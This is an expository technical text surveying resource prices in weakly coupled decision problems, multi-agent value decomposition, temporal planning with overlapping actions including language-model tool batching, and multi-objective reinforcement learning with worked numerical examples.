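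Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, explain when a suitable price is sure to exist. Broadly, the agent must be able to vary its choices continuously, with returns that do not increase and costs per unit that do not fall. These conditions do not cover yes-or-no decisions. They also address problems with several resources, where it is less obvious which price to change. Their procedure keeps a list of the combinations found so far and uses linear programming to calculate prices from it. It then adds the combination chosen at those prices, and stops when no new combination would improve the result.

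Even when no price selects the best combination, a price still gives an upper bound on that combination's value. The bound is the total value of the selected options after the charge, plus the price times the budget. At a price of 5/3, A breaks even, B is worth 1/3 after the charge, and the agent declines C. The budget contributes 8 × 5/3 = 13.33, so the bound is 13.67. Since all the values are whole numbers, no combination within the budget can be worth more than 13, so B with C, which is worth 13, is the best. *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks* (2023) gives the same bound for decisions that repeat over time, and notes that the most informative price is the one with the lowest bound.

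Brooks and Geoffrion point out that their linear program can also be read as a randomised plan. At a price of 5/3, the agent could always take B and take A with a probability of 2/3. Its average spending would then be 8 and its average gain 13.67, which is exactly the bound, but two times in three it would spend 10. This is acceptable for a budget that only has to hold on average, such as a monthly allowance for computing time, but not for a hard limit. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) draws the same distinction for agents that act repeatedly, between a hard budget that must hold however events turn out and a relaxed version that only limits expected use.

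Prices work better when many similar decisions share the budget. Suppose three copies of the problem share a budget of 24. If all three take B and two of them also take A, the total cost is 24 and the total value is 41, or 13.67 per copy. Giving each copy its own budget of 8 would yield a total value of only 39. At a price of 5/3, each copy does equally well with or without A, so something other than the price must determine which two take it.

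The weakly coupled Markov decision processes described earlier have this structure, with each subproblem changing state over time. In *Dynamic Driver Allocation Under Latent Demand Regimes* (2026), several stores share a fleet of drivers. The method subtracts a penalty for each driver from a store's reward, so it can solve each store's problem separately. Repeating this with different penalties shows how many drivers each store should use at each penalty. If ten stores have 100 possible states each, planning for them separately reduces the number of states to consider from 10²⁰ joint states to 1,000.

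The separate solutions satisfy the budget only on average, so the planner still has to turn them into a joint action that stays within the budget at each step. If a solution calls for repairing each of 100 machines with probability 0.2, independent draws will often select more than 20. *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) identifies this rounding step as one difficulty in moving from simpler problems to general weakly coupled ones. In *Projection-based Lyapunov method for fully heterogeneous weakly-coupled MDPs* (2025), the policy goes through the subproblems in a fixed order and lets as many as possible take their ideal action within the budgets. The paper proves that the loss per subproblem is at most proportional to 1/√N for N subproblems, even if they all differ.

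Hong and colleagues improve this to 1/N when the subproblems are identical. With N machines, the share in each state fluctuates randomly around its ideal, typically by about 1/√N. Their policy makes rewards and future states respond linearly to small fluctuations, so deviations above and below the ideal can cancel on average. The remaining loss includes an error proportional to 1/N from rounding ideal shares to whole numbers of machines. The linear rule works only near the ideal mix of states, so the policy applies it to as large a group of machines as it can and uses another rule to steer the rest towards that mix.

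In large systems, a loss of 1/N per machine keeps the total loss at each step below a fixed limit however many machines there are, whereas a loss of 1/√N lets the total grow with √N. Hong and colleagues assume that the planner knows all the probabilities and rewards, and that the system settles back to the ideal mix after a small disturbance. Their guarantee describes what happens as N grows, so it gives little information about an agent with three options and a budget of 8.

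### Learning a value for each agent

In reinforcement learning, agents learn the values of their actions by trial and error. A common way to train a team is to give the learning algorithm access to everything the agents see and do, and after training let each agent act on its own observations. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) compares several algorithms, including two that learn a separate value function for each agent.

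Value decomposition networks (VDN) model the value of a joint action as a sum, Q(h,a) ≈ Q₁(h₁,a₁) + … + Q_M(h_M,a_M). Here hₘ is the history of what agent m has observed and done, and h is the joint history. Each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own function. For this to work, the agents' individually best actions must together form the best joint action:

argmax Q(h,a) = (argmax Q₁(h₁,a₁), …, argmax Q_M(h_M,a_M))

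The individual-global-max property requires that when each agent picks the action with the highest individual value (its argmax), the resulting joint action also has the highest joint value. A joint value that is the sum of the agents' individual values always has this property, for the same reason that an agent can make separable decisions one at a time. But this only guarantees that the agents' choices maximize the learned sum. If the true joint value isn't a sum, those choices may not form the best joint action.

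QMIX, a more flexible algorithm, combines the individual values through a learned function f that need not be a sum. The only restriction on f is that raising one agent's value can never lower the joint value (∂f/∂Qₘ ≥ 0). The agents' individual best actions therefore still maximise the learned joint value. The restriction also means that each agent must rank its own actions in the same order whatever the others do.

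Bhustali and colleagues show how both methods fail with two broken components, each managed by a different agent. The system works if either component works, so one repair is enough. Suppose the repairs cost 10 and 20, and a system failure costs 100.

| | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 waits** | −100 | −20 |
| **Agent 1 repairs** | −10 | −30 |

The best joint action is for agent 1 to repair and agent 2 to wait. VDN fits a sum of one value per agent to the four payoffs by least squares, weighting each payoff equally. Each agent's fitted advantage from repairing is its average payoff when it repairs minus its average when it waits. Agent 1 averages −20 when it repairs and −60 when it waits, an advantage of 40. Agent 2 averages −25 and −55, an advantage of 30. Both agents therefore repair and get a joint payoff of −30, although agent 1 repairing alone would have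 given −10. The fitted sum values two repairs at −5 instead of −30.

If the system needed both components, the payoffs would be −100 if both agents wait, −110 if only agent 1 repairs, −120 if only agent 2 does, and −30 if both do. The differences between the averages would again be 40 and 30. So the additive fit gives the agents the same preferences whether the system needs one repair or two.

The result depends on how often each joint action appears in the training data. If the data contained no cases of both agents waiting, a sum could match the other three payoffs exactly. It would then give both waiting a value of −10 − 20 + 30 = 0, higher than any of the others, and both agents would wait while the system failed. Adding a few cases of both waiting to the data would shift the fitted values back towards favouring repair.

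QMIX can't represent the table either, because agent 2 should repair if agent 1 waits and wait if agent 1 repairs, and QMIX allows only one ranking of agent 2's actions, whatever agent 1 does. Its closest fit gives −100 if both wait and −20 in the other three cases. This fit requires each agent's own value to be higher for repairing, so both repair. The agents could choose correctly if agent 2's own value were higher for waiting. But QMIX would then have to value both waiting at least as highly as agent 2 repairing alone, when the true payoff for both waiting is at least 80 lower.

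Bhustali and colleagues simulated four deteriorating components to see how much this matters in larger problems. At each step, each component's agent can repair it, inspect it or do nothing, which gives 81 joint actions. They varied how many components the system needs and compared the agents' costs with those of a near-optimal central planner. The costs below come from the best of ten training runs for each learning method.

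| Method | One component is enough | All four are needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Central planner** | 50.4 | 747.5 |
| **One learner choosing joint actions** | 50.8 | 750.2 |
| **QMIX** | 56.7 | 747.5 |
| **VDN** | 58.2 | 746.6 |
| **Best fixed inspection rule** | 70.2 | 913.0 |

When the system needs all four components, the decomposition methods do as well as the planner, and VDN's slightly lower cost is within sampling error. When one component is enough, QMIX costs 12.5% more than the planner and VDN about 15% more. The average excess cost across all the decentralized algorithms is 0.3% in the first case and 10.3% in the second. The losses relative to an optimal plan may be larger, because the planner ran for 48 hours without proving that its plans were optimal. QMIX and VDN still cost much less than the fixed rule.

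Missing information is only part of the cause. In one of the other algorithms, every agent receives the full joint information but chooses its action separately, and the excess cost still rises from about 0.3% to 6.8%. The two-agent example is also only a partial explanation, because it predicts that agents will repair too often. Some of the trained agents did, but others mistimed their inspections or took too much risk.

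Averaging over the other agents' actions also misleads agents when nothing is redundant. Bhustali and colleagues tested the algorithms on the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose from three actions. They receive 11 if both play the first action, but lose 30 if one plays the first and the other plays the second. Averaged over the partner's three actions, the first action is worth (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, so each agent rates it poorly when judging alone. VDN never earned more than 6 per round, and QMIX reached 11 in only a few runs. The algorithms in which a single learner chose both agents' actions consistently reached 11.

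One remedy is to keep the sum and learn a correction for what it leaves out. In *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018) solve small problems separately, combine their values, and train a neural network to correct the result. They tested this on fishing boats sharing a fish stock and on a car avoiding several pedestrians. In both cases, the corrected policy outperformed both the uncorrected one and a policy trained on the full problem from the start. The method is also relevant to a single agent whose modules have separate rewards.

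In the repair example, the correction would subtract 25 when both agents act the same way and add 25 when they act differently, which restores the true payoffs exactly. But because the correction depends on both agents' actions, they can no longer find the best joint action by each consulting only its own values. Two agents can easily search all their joint actions, but twenty agents with two actions each would again have to search 1,048,576 combinations, unless the correction is a sum of local terms that variable elimination can handle.

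## Actions that overlap in time

With the planning methods in the previous section, an agent chooses actions without considering how long they take. When actions have durations, the agent also has to decide when to start each one, and it may start a new action while others are still in progress. Whether two actions conflict can then depend on their timing, and the agent can reach some goals only by overlapping two actions.

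### Actions with a duration

Planning researchers write their problems in PDDL, a shared language that lists each action's conditions (what must be true for the agent to perform it) and effects (what it changes). In *PDDL2.1*, Fox and Long (2011) describe the version they designed for the 2002 planning competition, which added durative actions (actions that take time). A condition can apply at the start of a durative action, throughout it or at its end. Facts change instantly, at either the start or the end.

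Their example is a crane that takes 5 units of time to load a truck.

| | Conditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | truck and cargo are at the depot, crane is empty | crane holds the cargo, cargo has left the depot floor |
| **Throughout** | truck is at the depot | |
| **End** | crane holds the cargo | cargo is in the truck, crane is empty |

"Throughout" excludes the first and last instants, so the truck can drive off at the moment loading finishes. If the truck's presence were also an end condition, the truck would have to leave slightly later. The crane has to hold the cargo at the end but not throughout, so a planner may use the crane for something else in between.

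Quantities such as fuel need more care because real actions use them up gradually. Fox and Long's cautious approach is to subtract everything an action will consume as soon as it starts, and to add what it produces only when it ends. If a rover with 10 units of energy begins a drive that needs 8, only 2 are left for other activities from that moment, so they can't use energy the drive still needs. But the planner also rejects some workable plans, such as digging with energy that an unfinished recharge has already supplied.

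*The Case for Durative Actions* (2011) argues that the language is still too limited, because a real action may have effects partway through or conditions that apply for only part of its duration. Fox and Long proposed breaking such an action into several shorter ones. The paper objects that this ignores how engineers model and run complex systems.

### When actions exclude each other

Two actions are mutually exclusive, or mutex, if a plan may not perform them at the same instant. Fox and Long define this first for instantaneous actions. Two of them are mutex if at least one of the following holds:

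- One changes a fact that appears in the other's conditions.
- One makes a fact true and the other makes it false.
- One changes a number that the other reads.
- Both change the same number, unless both only add to it or subtract from it.

The exception exists because additions give the same total in any order. Fox and Long call the general principle "no moving targets", meaning that no action may rely on a value at the instant another action is changing it.

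For durative actions, the planner applies this test to the starts and ends. Two durative actions may overlap if neither one's start or end interferes with a condition that must hold throughout the other, and if no two mutex starts or ends coincide. The planner has to put a gap, however small, between mutex starts or ends because nobody can time two real events to coincide exactly.

The rule is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose one action needs either a torch or a lamp to be on, and another switches the torch off. If both lights are on, the first action is safe whatever happens to the torch, but the rule still forbids the two actions from happening at the same instant. Fox and Long accept this because a more permissive rule would apparently require the planner to check every possible order of the actions, while theirs requires only a quick comparison of what each action depends on and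 changes.

Mutual exclusion covers only conflicts that make a combination of actions unacceptable to the planner. Two actions that are not mutually exclusive can still combine poorly, as with the two jobs whose combined tedium outweighed their pay.

### The match and the fuse

*Temporal Planning*, a tutorial for the Unified Planning software library, describes a standard test problem in which an agent in a dark cellar has three matches and must mend three fuses. The action of lighting a match lasts 6 units of time, and the light comes on when the action starts and goes off when it ends. Mending a fuse takes 5 units and requires a free hand at the start and light throughout.

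The agent needs light to mend a fuse, and the cellar is dark except while a match is burning. It therefore has to mend each fuse while a match burns. Doing one action after the other can't work, however many matches the agent has.

In the tutorial's plan, the agent lights the first match at time 0, starts repairing a fuse at 0.01 and finishes at 5.01, before the match goes out at 6. It lights the other matches at 6.01 and 12.02, and finishes the last fuse at 17.03. Each fuse needs its own match because the agent can repair only one at a time, and two repairs would take 10 units, while a match burns for only 6.

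The gap of 0.01 is needed because lighting the match changes the light and mending depends on it, so the two starts are mutex. Another gap is needed before the match goes out. If a match burned for exactly 5 units, there would be no solution, because the repair needs a small gap at both ends.

### Which planners can find such plans

*When is Temporal Planning Really Temporal?* (Cushing, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2007) introduced the term "required concurrency" for problems in which every solution contains overlapping actions. It also gave a simple test for whether a planning language can express such problems. The test is whether the language allows actions with a temporal gap, meaning actions whose conditions and effects do not all occur at a single point in time. Lighting a match has a temporal gap because the light comes on at the start and goes off at the end.

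Without temporal gaps, the planner can treat each action as if everything important happened at one instant. It can then put those instants in order and space them out until no two actions overlap, so every solvable problem has a sequential solution. Cushing and colleagues prove that a version of PDDL2.1 can express required concurrency if and only if it allows temporal gaps. This result applies to languages, and a particular problem may contain gaps without requiring overlap.

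This analysis exposed a weakness in the planners that won the competition's temporal track in 2002, 2004 and 2006. An action could start at any of infinitely many times, so these planners considered only a few, called decision epochs, just after another action starts or ends. This is enough for the match and the fuse, because the agent can start mending the fuse just after it lights the match. But suppose there is only one match, and the agent has to make a recording that takes 2 units, starts in the light and ends in the dark. It must start the recording between times 4 and 6, when nothing else starts or ends. A decision-epoch planner tries just after 0, when the recording would end in the light, and just after 6, when it is already dark, and concludes that there is no plan.

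Cushing and colleagues tried letting the planner also line up the *end* of an action with an event. This would solve the recording problem, since the recording can end just after the match goes out. But it fails on longer chains of dependencies, where a third action may have to fit into a stretch of time that matters only because of an action the planner adds later. By then the search has moved past that time.

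Their solution, an algorithm called TEMPO, first chooses the order of the starts and ends, then assigns times. For the recording, it would choose the order "light match, start recording, match goes out, recording ends". If the recording starts at time s, this order requires s < 6 and s + 2 > 6, so any s between 4 and 6 works. They prove that TEMPO finds a plan whenever one exists and that it can find the shortest one. In 2007, TEMPO was only a design, and its speed was unknown.

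The weakness had gone unnoticed because none of the competition's problems seems to have required concurrency. In *Evaluating Temporal Planning Domains*, Cushing, Kambhampati and colleagues later considered what this meant for designing test problems.

Problems that require concurrency are still hard for planners. Micheli, Scala and Valentini (2026), in *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+*, gave several planners 20 match-and-fuse problems and 60 problems of three other kinds, with a limit of 30 minutes each.

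| Planner | Match and fuse (of 20) | All problems (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| **ARIES** | 20 | 59 |
| **TFLAP** | 20 | 22 |
| **ENHSP, weighted A\* search** | 12 | 67 |
| **OPTIC** | 9 | 36 |
| **ENHSP, greedy search** | 7 | 58 |
| **TAMER** | 7 | 42 |
| **Patty** | 4 | 19 |
| **NextFLAP** | 2 | 9 |

TFLAP, OPTIC, Patty and NextFLAP could not attempt one of the four kinds of problem, which lowers their totals. The ranking also depends heavily on the choice of problems. Patty did poorly here, but *Temporal Numeric Planning with Patterns* (2024), which introduced it, reports strong results on ten other sets of problems that require concurrency.

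ENHSP, which solved the most problems overall, wasn't designed for durative actions. Micheli and colleagues translated the problems for it, turning each durative action into an instantaneous start, a clock that runs while the action is under way, and an instantaneous end. Reading or changing a value locks it against conflicting uses until time moves on, which enforces mutual exclusion. A counter goes up when an action starts and down when it ends, and it must be back at zero for the plan to succeed.

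### When to decide again

All these planners know in advance how long each action takes. If durations and results are uncertain, a fixed timetable soon goes wrong, and the agent needs a rule for when to make its next decision. Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan, in *Learning to Take Concurrent Actions*, study an agent that repeatedly picks a set of actions to run together, each of which may last several steps. They compare three rules:

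- **Any:** the agent decides again as soon as one action ends, and interrupts the others.
- **All:** the agent waits until every action has ended.
- **Continue:** the agent decides again as soon as one action ends, but lets the others run and can only add to them.

Suppose an agent has three jobs. A takes 2 minutes, B takes 10, and C takes 8 but can't start until A has finished.

| Rule | Best schedule | Minutes |
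|---|---|---|
| **One job at a time** | A, then B, then C | 20 |
| **All** | A alone, then B with C | 12 |
| **Continue** | A with B, adding C when A ends | 10 |
| **Any, if B keeps its progress** | A with B, then B with C | 10 |
| **Any, if B has to start over** | A, then B, then C | 20 |

Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan prove that the best policy under "any" is at least as good as the best under "continue", followed in the same way by "all" and then by running one action at a time. "Any" is never worse than "continue" because the agent can immediately restart whatever it interrupted, and it can also drop an action that has become useless.

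This ranking depends on actions keeping their progress when interrupted. They do in Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan's model, where each action's behaviour depends only on the current state and the state records any progress. In the last row of the table, B loses its progress whenever another job ends, so running it alongside C saves nothing and "any" becomes the worst of the three rules.

The three rules were tested in a simulated building where an agent had to walk through locked doors. Each door had two locks, so the agent needed to hold two keys at once. Fetching each key took a different amount of time, and the agent sometimes dropped a key it was holding. All three rules led to faster routes than taking one action at a time. "Any" was the fastest, "continue" was almost as fast, and "all" was the slowest of the three.

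The ranking by learning speed was different. Under "all", the agent needed to make fewer decisions per trip and settled on a policy sooner than under "any". It also learned faster under "continue" than under "any", which makes "continue" a good compromise when training time is limited.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with Concurrent Temporally Extended Actions* (Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan, 2013) includes a simpler version of the task with one key. The one-at-a-time agent walked to the door and then waited six steps for the key, while the concurrent agent started fetching the key on the way. In this version, however, the agent learned a better policy under "all" than under "any". This is consistent with the proof, which compares the best possible policies, because a learning agent may not reach them. Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan suggest that "all" made learning less noisy.

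In this version, actions can run at the same time only if they change separate parts of the state, although one action may depend on a part that another changes. For example, walking depends on whether the agent has the key, but only the key actions change that. This keeps prediction simple, because the probability of a joint outcome over a single step is the product of the probabilities of each action's outcome.

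### Thinking while the world moves

The decision rules above assume that deciding takes no time, so the state stays the same while the agent decides. *Thinking While Moving* (2020) points out that well-known successes of reinforcement learning in games and robotics made the same assumption. This is harmless in a board game, where the position doesn't change until the player moves. But a robot that keeps moving while it decides will act in a different state from the one it observed. The paper tests its approach on simulated tasks and on a real robot that had to choose its next movement while it was grasping objects.

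If a robot's hand moves at 20 cm per second and the robot takes 0.3 seconds to choose its next movement, the hand will be 6 cm further on when that movement begins. Given its current movement and thinking time, the robot can predict where the hand will be and plan from there. Thinking for longer may improve the choice, but it also makes the prediction less reliable, especially if other things are moving too.

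Language-model agents have the same problem on a longer timescale. Suppose an agent sees a ticket for £50, reasons for 20 seconds and orders it. The price may have risen in the meantime, and the agent can't predict this the way a robot predicts its own hand. If another agent made the change, the outdated observation is called a stale read. In PDDL2.1's terms, the agent checked the price when its reasoning started, but the price has to be right when the order goes through. If the agent makes the order valid only at £50 or less, the price is checked at that later point.

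An agent can also keep working while a slow tool runs (asynchronous tool use). The program around the model determines which decision rule the agent follows. If the program waits for every result before it calls the model again, the agent follows "all". If it passes on each result as it arrives and leaves the other tools running, the agent follows "continue". "Any" would mean cancelling the unfinished calls, which usually wastes work because a cancelled download or test run often has to start over.

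Some software tasks require concurrency. For example, an agent may have to run website tests that work only while a web server is running. If the command that starts the server doesn't return until the server stops, an agent that waits for each call to finish will never run the tests. It has to start the server in the background, which splits one long action into a start and a stop. The agent might then never stop the server. With a counter like the one in Micheli and colleagues' translation, the task would not count as finished while anything was still running.

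### Several tool calls at once

A language-model agent saves time by putting several tool calls in one response, but most of the saving may come from generating fewer responses rather than from running the tools together. Suppose an agent needs five lookups that take 1 second each, and every model response takes 3 seconds, including the final answer. Requesting one lookup per response takes 23 seconds in total. Requesting all five in one response takes 11 seconds if the lookups run one after another and 7 seconds if they run together, so 12 of the 16 seconds saved come from generating fewer responses.

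| Method | Calculation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| **One call per response** | 5 × (3 + 1) + 3 | 23 |
| **One batch, run in sequence** | 3 + 5 + 3 | 11 |
| **One batch, run in parallel** | 3 + 1 + 3 | 7 |

Batching the calls saves 12 seconds because the model responds twice instead of six times. Running them in parallel saves only 4 more seconds. If one lookup takes 30 seconds, the parallel batch takes 36 seconds, and under the "all" rule the agent is idle for most of that time even though four results are already available.

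The model writes the whole batch of tool calls before it gets any results, so it can easily miss a dependency between them. A PDDL planner can compare the conditions and effects listed in each action's description, but a language model usually has to infer those conditions and effects from the tool's name and documentation. If it batches a call that renames a function with a call that runs the tests, the tests may run before, during or after the change. These calls are mutually exclusive (mutex), and the developer can fix the problem by running them in the intended order.

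Running the calls in order doesn't help if one call's arguments depend on another's result. Suppose an agent wants to open the file that contains a certain function but doesn't know which file that is. It can search for the function and, in the same batch, open the file it thinks is most likely. With the same timings, this takes 7 seconds if the guess is correct. If the guess is wrong, the agent reads the search result and opens the right file, which takes 11 seconds in total, the same as if it had waited for the search. If it guesses correctly three times out of four, the average is 8 seconds, and each wrong guess only adds one unnecessary call.

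A wrong guess does more harm when the call changes something. Suppose an agent cancels a traveller's old booking and makes a new one in the same batch. If the new booking fails, the traveller has neither. Making the new booking first prevents this only if the program stops the batch when a call fails. If new bookings fail one time in 50 and losing the trip costs £500, batching the calls costs £10 on average and saves 4 seconds.

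## One choice, several objectives

The planning methods in the last two sections compare joint choices by a single number, such as total value or finishing time. A doctor choosing a dose of painkiller has to consider two numbers, one for pain relief and one for alertness. Suppose there are three possible doses, and the doctor scores each from 0 to 10 on both.

| Dose | Pain relief | Alertness |
|---|---|---|
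| **High** | 10 | 0 |
| **Medium** | 4 | 4 |
| **None** | 0 | 10 |

Researchers represent such results with a vector-valued reward, a list with one number for each objective. An option is Pareto efficient if no available alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All three doses are efficient because switching from any of them to another gains on one objective and loses on the other. A drug scoring 3 for relief and 4 for alertness would not be efficient, because the medium dose gives more relief and the same alertness.

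Pareto efficiency only rules options out. To choose among the efficient ones, the doctor needs a way to rank them. The usual way is scalarisation, which turns each vector into a single number.

### What weighted sums miss

The simplest scalarisation is a weighted sum. If relief has weight w and alertness has weight 1 − w, the high dose is worth 10w, no drug is worth 10(1 − w), and the medium dose is worth 4 whatever w is. One of the weights is always at least a half, so the better of the high dose and no drug is always worth at least 5. A weighted sum therefore never selects the medium dose, although it is efficient and many patients would prefer it. The medium dose could be selected only if its two scores added up to more than 10.

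The same gap stopped any price from selecting options B and C under the budget of 8. A weight, like a price, sets a fixed rate of exchange, and at every fixed rate some other dose scores higher than the medium one.

Other formulas do select the medium dose. If the doctor scores each dose by its worse objective, min(relief, alertness), the medium dose gets 4 and the others get 0. So the doctor can pick the balanced option using a single score, as long as that score isn't a weighted sum.

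Weighted sums remain popular because an agent can total the weighted rewards from each step and use ordinary reinforcement learning without changes. According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021), designers usually guess some weights, train the agent, look at what it does and adjust them. This covers only a few of the possible weights, and the effect of a change is hard to predict, since doubling the weight on a power station's output needn't double the output. Hayes and colleagues mention a study that trained a controller for a mechanical clutch on a single reward, with acceptable results. A later study tried several utility functions on the same task and found better controllers.

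### The average or each case

Suppose the doctor instead gives half the patients the high dose and the other half nothing. Relief and alertness each average 5, which beats the medium dose on both objectives, but every patient scores 0 on one of them.

Whether this plan is better depends on when the doctor applies the utility function u, which here is the minimum of the two scores. Let R be the return, the total reward vector from one run, with later rewards possibly discounted. The doctor can apply u to the average return, which gives the utility of expected returns, u(E[R]), or apply u to each run's return and then average the results, which gives the expected utility of returns, E[u(R)].

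| Plan | u(E[R]) | E[u(R)] |
|---|---|---|
| **Half high dose, half none** | min(5, 5) = 5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 |
| **Medium dose for everyone** | 4 | 4 |

The two always agree when u is a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. They can disagree when u is non-linear.

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) recommends the utility of expected returns when an agent will follow a policy many times and only the average result matters. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter balancing cost and comfort over many journeys. The expected utility of the returns is right when each run matters by itself. Medical treatment is the standard example, and *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) explains that each patient cares about their own outcome, not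 the average. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most work on multi-objective planning and learning nevertheless uses the utility of expected returns.

One likely reason is that expected utility is harder to learn. *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization* (2024) points out that a non-linear utility invalidates the Bellman equation. Most reinforcement learning relies on this equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. It works only if the agent can ignore rewards it has already collected.

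Suppose an agent wants to maximise the smaller of two totals and can add either (4,1) or (1,3) to them. If it has already collected (5,0), the options lead to (9,1) and (6,3), so (1,3) is better. If it has collected (0,5), they lead to (4,6) and (1,8), so (4,1) is better. The agent can account for this dependence by including its running totals in the state, but it then has many more states to learn about.

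### Thresholds

A threshold is a natural way to protect one objective. The doctor could require an alertness of at least 3 and choose the medium dose, which gives the most relief of the doses that qualify. In general, the agent maximises r₁ subject to r₂ ≥ t, where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards and t is the threshold. To learn such a rule, an agent can estimate a separate long-term value for each objective. In each state, it discards the actions whose value on the protected objective is below t, then takes the remaining action with the highest value on the other objective.

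The rule needs a fallback for when no option reaches the threshold. It is also abrupt, because a dose with alertness 2.9 and relief 9 would lose to the medium dose.

*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that when random events affect outcomes, widely used methods that choose actions by their estimated values can miss the policy with the best utility of expected returns. For example, suppose a drone must deliver at least 80% of its parcels on average and otherwise be as quick as possible. Good and bad weather are equally likely.

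| Weather | Flight | Parcels delivered | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | fast | 90% | 1 |
| **Good** | slow | 100% | 2 |
| **Bad** | fast | 60% | 1 |
| **Bad** | slow | 80% | 8 |

If the drone applies the threshold separately in each kind of weather, it flies fast in good weather and slowly in bad weather. It delivers 85% of its parcels and takes 4.5 hours on average. The best policy is the reverse, which delivers exactly 80% and takes 1.5 hours on average. The drone can't find this policy by looking only at its options in bad weather, because a fast flight there is acceptable only when slow flights in good weather make up for it.

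### Strict priorities

An agent can also rank its objectives and let a lower one count only where the higher ones leave a choice. This is a lexicographic order, named after the way a dictionary looks at the second letter only when the first letters are the same. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, use a version with some slack:

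Πᵢ = {π ∈ Πᵢ₋₁ : max Jᵢ₋₁(π′) − Jᵢ₋₁(π) ≤ εᵢ₋₁}

Here Πᵢ is the set of policies still allowed when the agent turns to objective i, and J measures how well a policy does on an objective. The maximum is over all policies π′ in Πᵢ₋₁. The agent keeps every policy within ε of the best and considers only those for the next objective. This always leaves at least one policy, whereas a fixed threshold may rule out all of them.

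Suppose the doctor puts relief first. With no slack, only the high dose is allowed, and alertness is never considered. A slack of 6 also allows the medium dose, which wins because it leaves the patient more alert. So priorities with slack can select the balanced option that no weights could. But a slack of 10 allows all three options, and the doctor gives no drug. The outcome jumps from one dose to another as the slack grows, and the method doesn't determine the right amount of slack.

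If the slack is too small, the lower-priority objectives have no effect on the choice. Exact ties on the top objective are rare when values are continuous, so without slack, a robot whose top priority is to stay as far as possible from people would give up any amount of work for another millimetre of distance.

Prioritised soft Q-decomposition, the method Rietz and colleagues introduced, learns such a policy one task at a time.

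1. The agent learns the top task alone. This gives Q₁(s,a), the long-term value of taking action a in state s.
2. In each state, it permits only the actions whose value is within ε₁ of the best. An indicator c₁(s,a) is 1 for these actions and 0 for the others.
3. It learns the next task using only permitted actions, and continues down the list in the same way.

For n tasks, the combined value of an action is

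Q(s,a) = ln c₁(s,a) + … + ln cₙ₋₁(s,a) + Qₙ(s,a).

Since ln 1 is 0 and ln 0 is treated as −∞, a permitted action keeps its value for the last task and a forbidden one is never chosen. An arbiter, which combines the tasks' recommendations, then picks each action with probability proportional to e^Q. This "soft" choice keeps several good actions in use instead of only the best, so the higher tasks leave more options for the lower ones.

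Suppose a robot near an obstacle can choose from four actions. Its first priority is to avoid collisions, with a slack of 2, and its second is to reach a goal.

| Action | Avoiding collisions | Reaching the goal | Sum | Probability under priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight on** | −5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| **Right** | −1 | 5 | 4 | 88% |
| **Left** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 12% |
| **Stop** | 0 | 0 | 0 | under 1% |

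A robot that adds the values of its objectives prefers to drive straight at the obstacle, because the goal is attractive enough to outweigh the risk. Strict priorities rule out that action, however attractive the goal is. With no slack, they would also rule out turning right, and the robot would nearly always go left.

Rietz and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which an agent had to get around an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U to reach a goal above it. They first trained the agent separately on avoiding the obstacle and on reaching the goal, then combined the two tasks without further training. The agent never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck inside the curve because it had learned the value of heading for the goal with no obstacle in the way. After they retrained the lower-priority task, reaching the goal, on data saved from the earlier training, the agent learned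 to back out of the curve and go around the obstacle, and it did as well as a dedicated route planner.

They then compared prioritised soft Q-decomposition with five alternatives, including one that replaced the ban on forbidden actions with a penalty. The methods that began by training on obstacle avoidance all learned it almost perfectly. Once they started learning the route to the goal, only prioritised soft Q-decomposition still avoided every collision. It scored lower on reaching the goal than some of the others, which saved time by driving through the obstacle. In a test on a simulated robot arm with nine controls, it again kept the arm out of a forbidden area, while an agent that added the two tasks' values moved the arm straight through it.

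The designer still has to choose the slack, and Rietz and colleagues list this as the main limitation. The slack is in the units of the learned values, which may be hard to interpret. They suggest looking at the values in a few important situations and setting the slack to exclude the unwanted actions. The slack also applies at every step, so losses can add up. If the agent gives up ε each time and discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, the loss on the top task can reach ε/(1 − γ), or 100 times ε when γ is 0.99.

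### Constraints on the average

A constrained Markov decision process has one objective to maximise and limits on the averages of the others. The Lagrange multiplier λ, which served earlier as the price of a shared resource, now serves as the price of falling short:

maximise J₁(π) + λ(J₂(π) − c), with λ ≥ 0

J₁ and J₂ are the average returns on the two objectives, and c is the minimum allowed for J₂. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ as before, now according to whether J₂ falls short of c. Such methods are called primal-dual. The designer chooses a limit instead of a weight, which is often easier because people can understand "at most one complaint per thousand customers" without knowing anything about the algorithm.

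For the doctor, the limit might be an average alertness of at least 3. When the multiplier λ is below 1, the high dose has the highest total, and when λ is above 1, giving no drug does. The medium dose never has the highest total, so λ moves back and forth around 1. The solution is to give 70% of patients the high dose and the rest no drug, which averages 7 for relief and exactly 3 for alertness.

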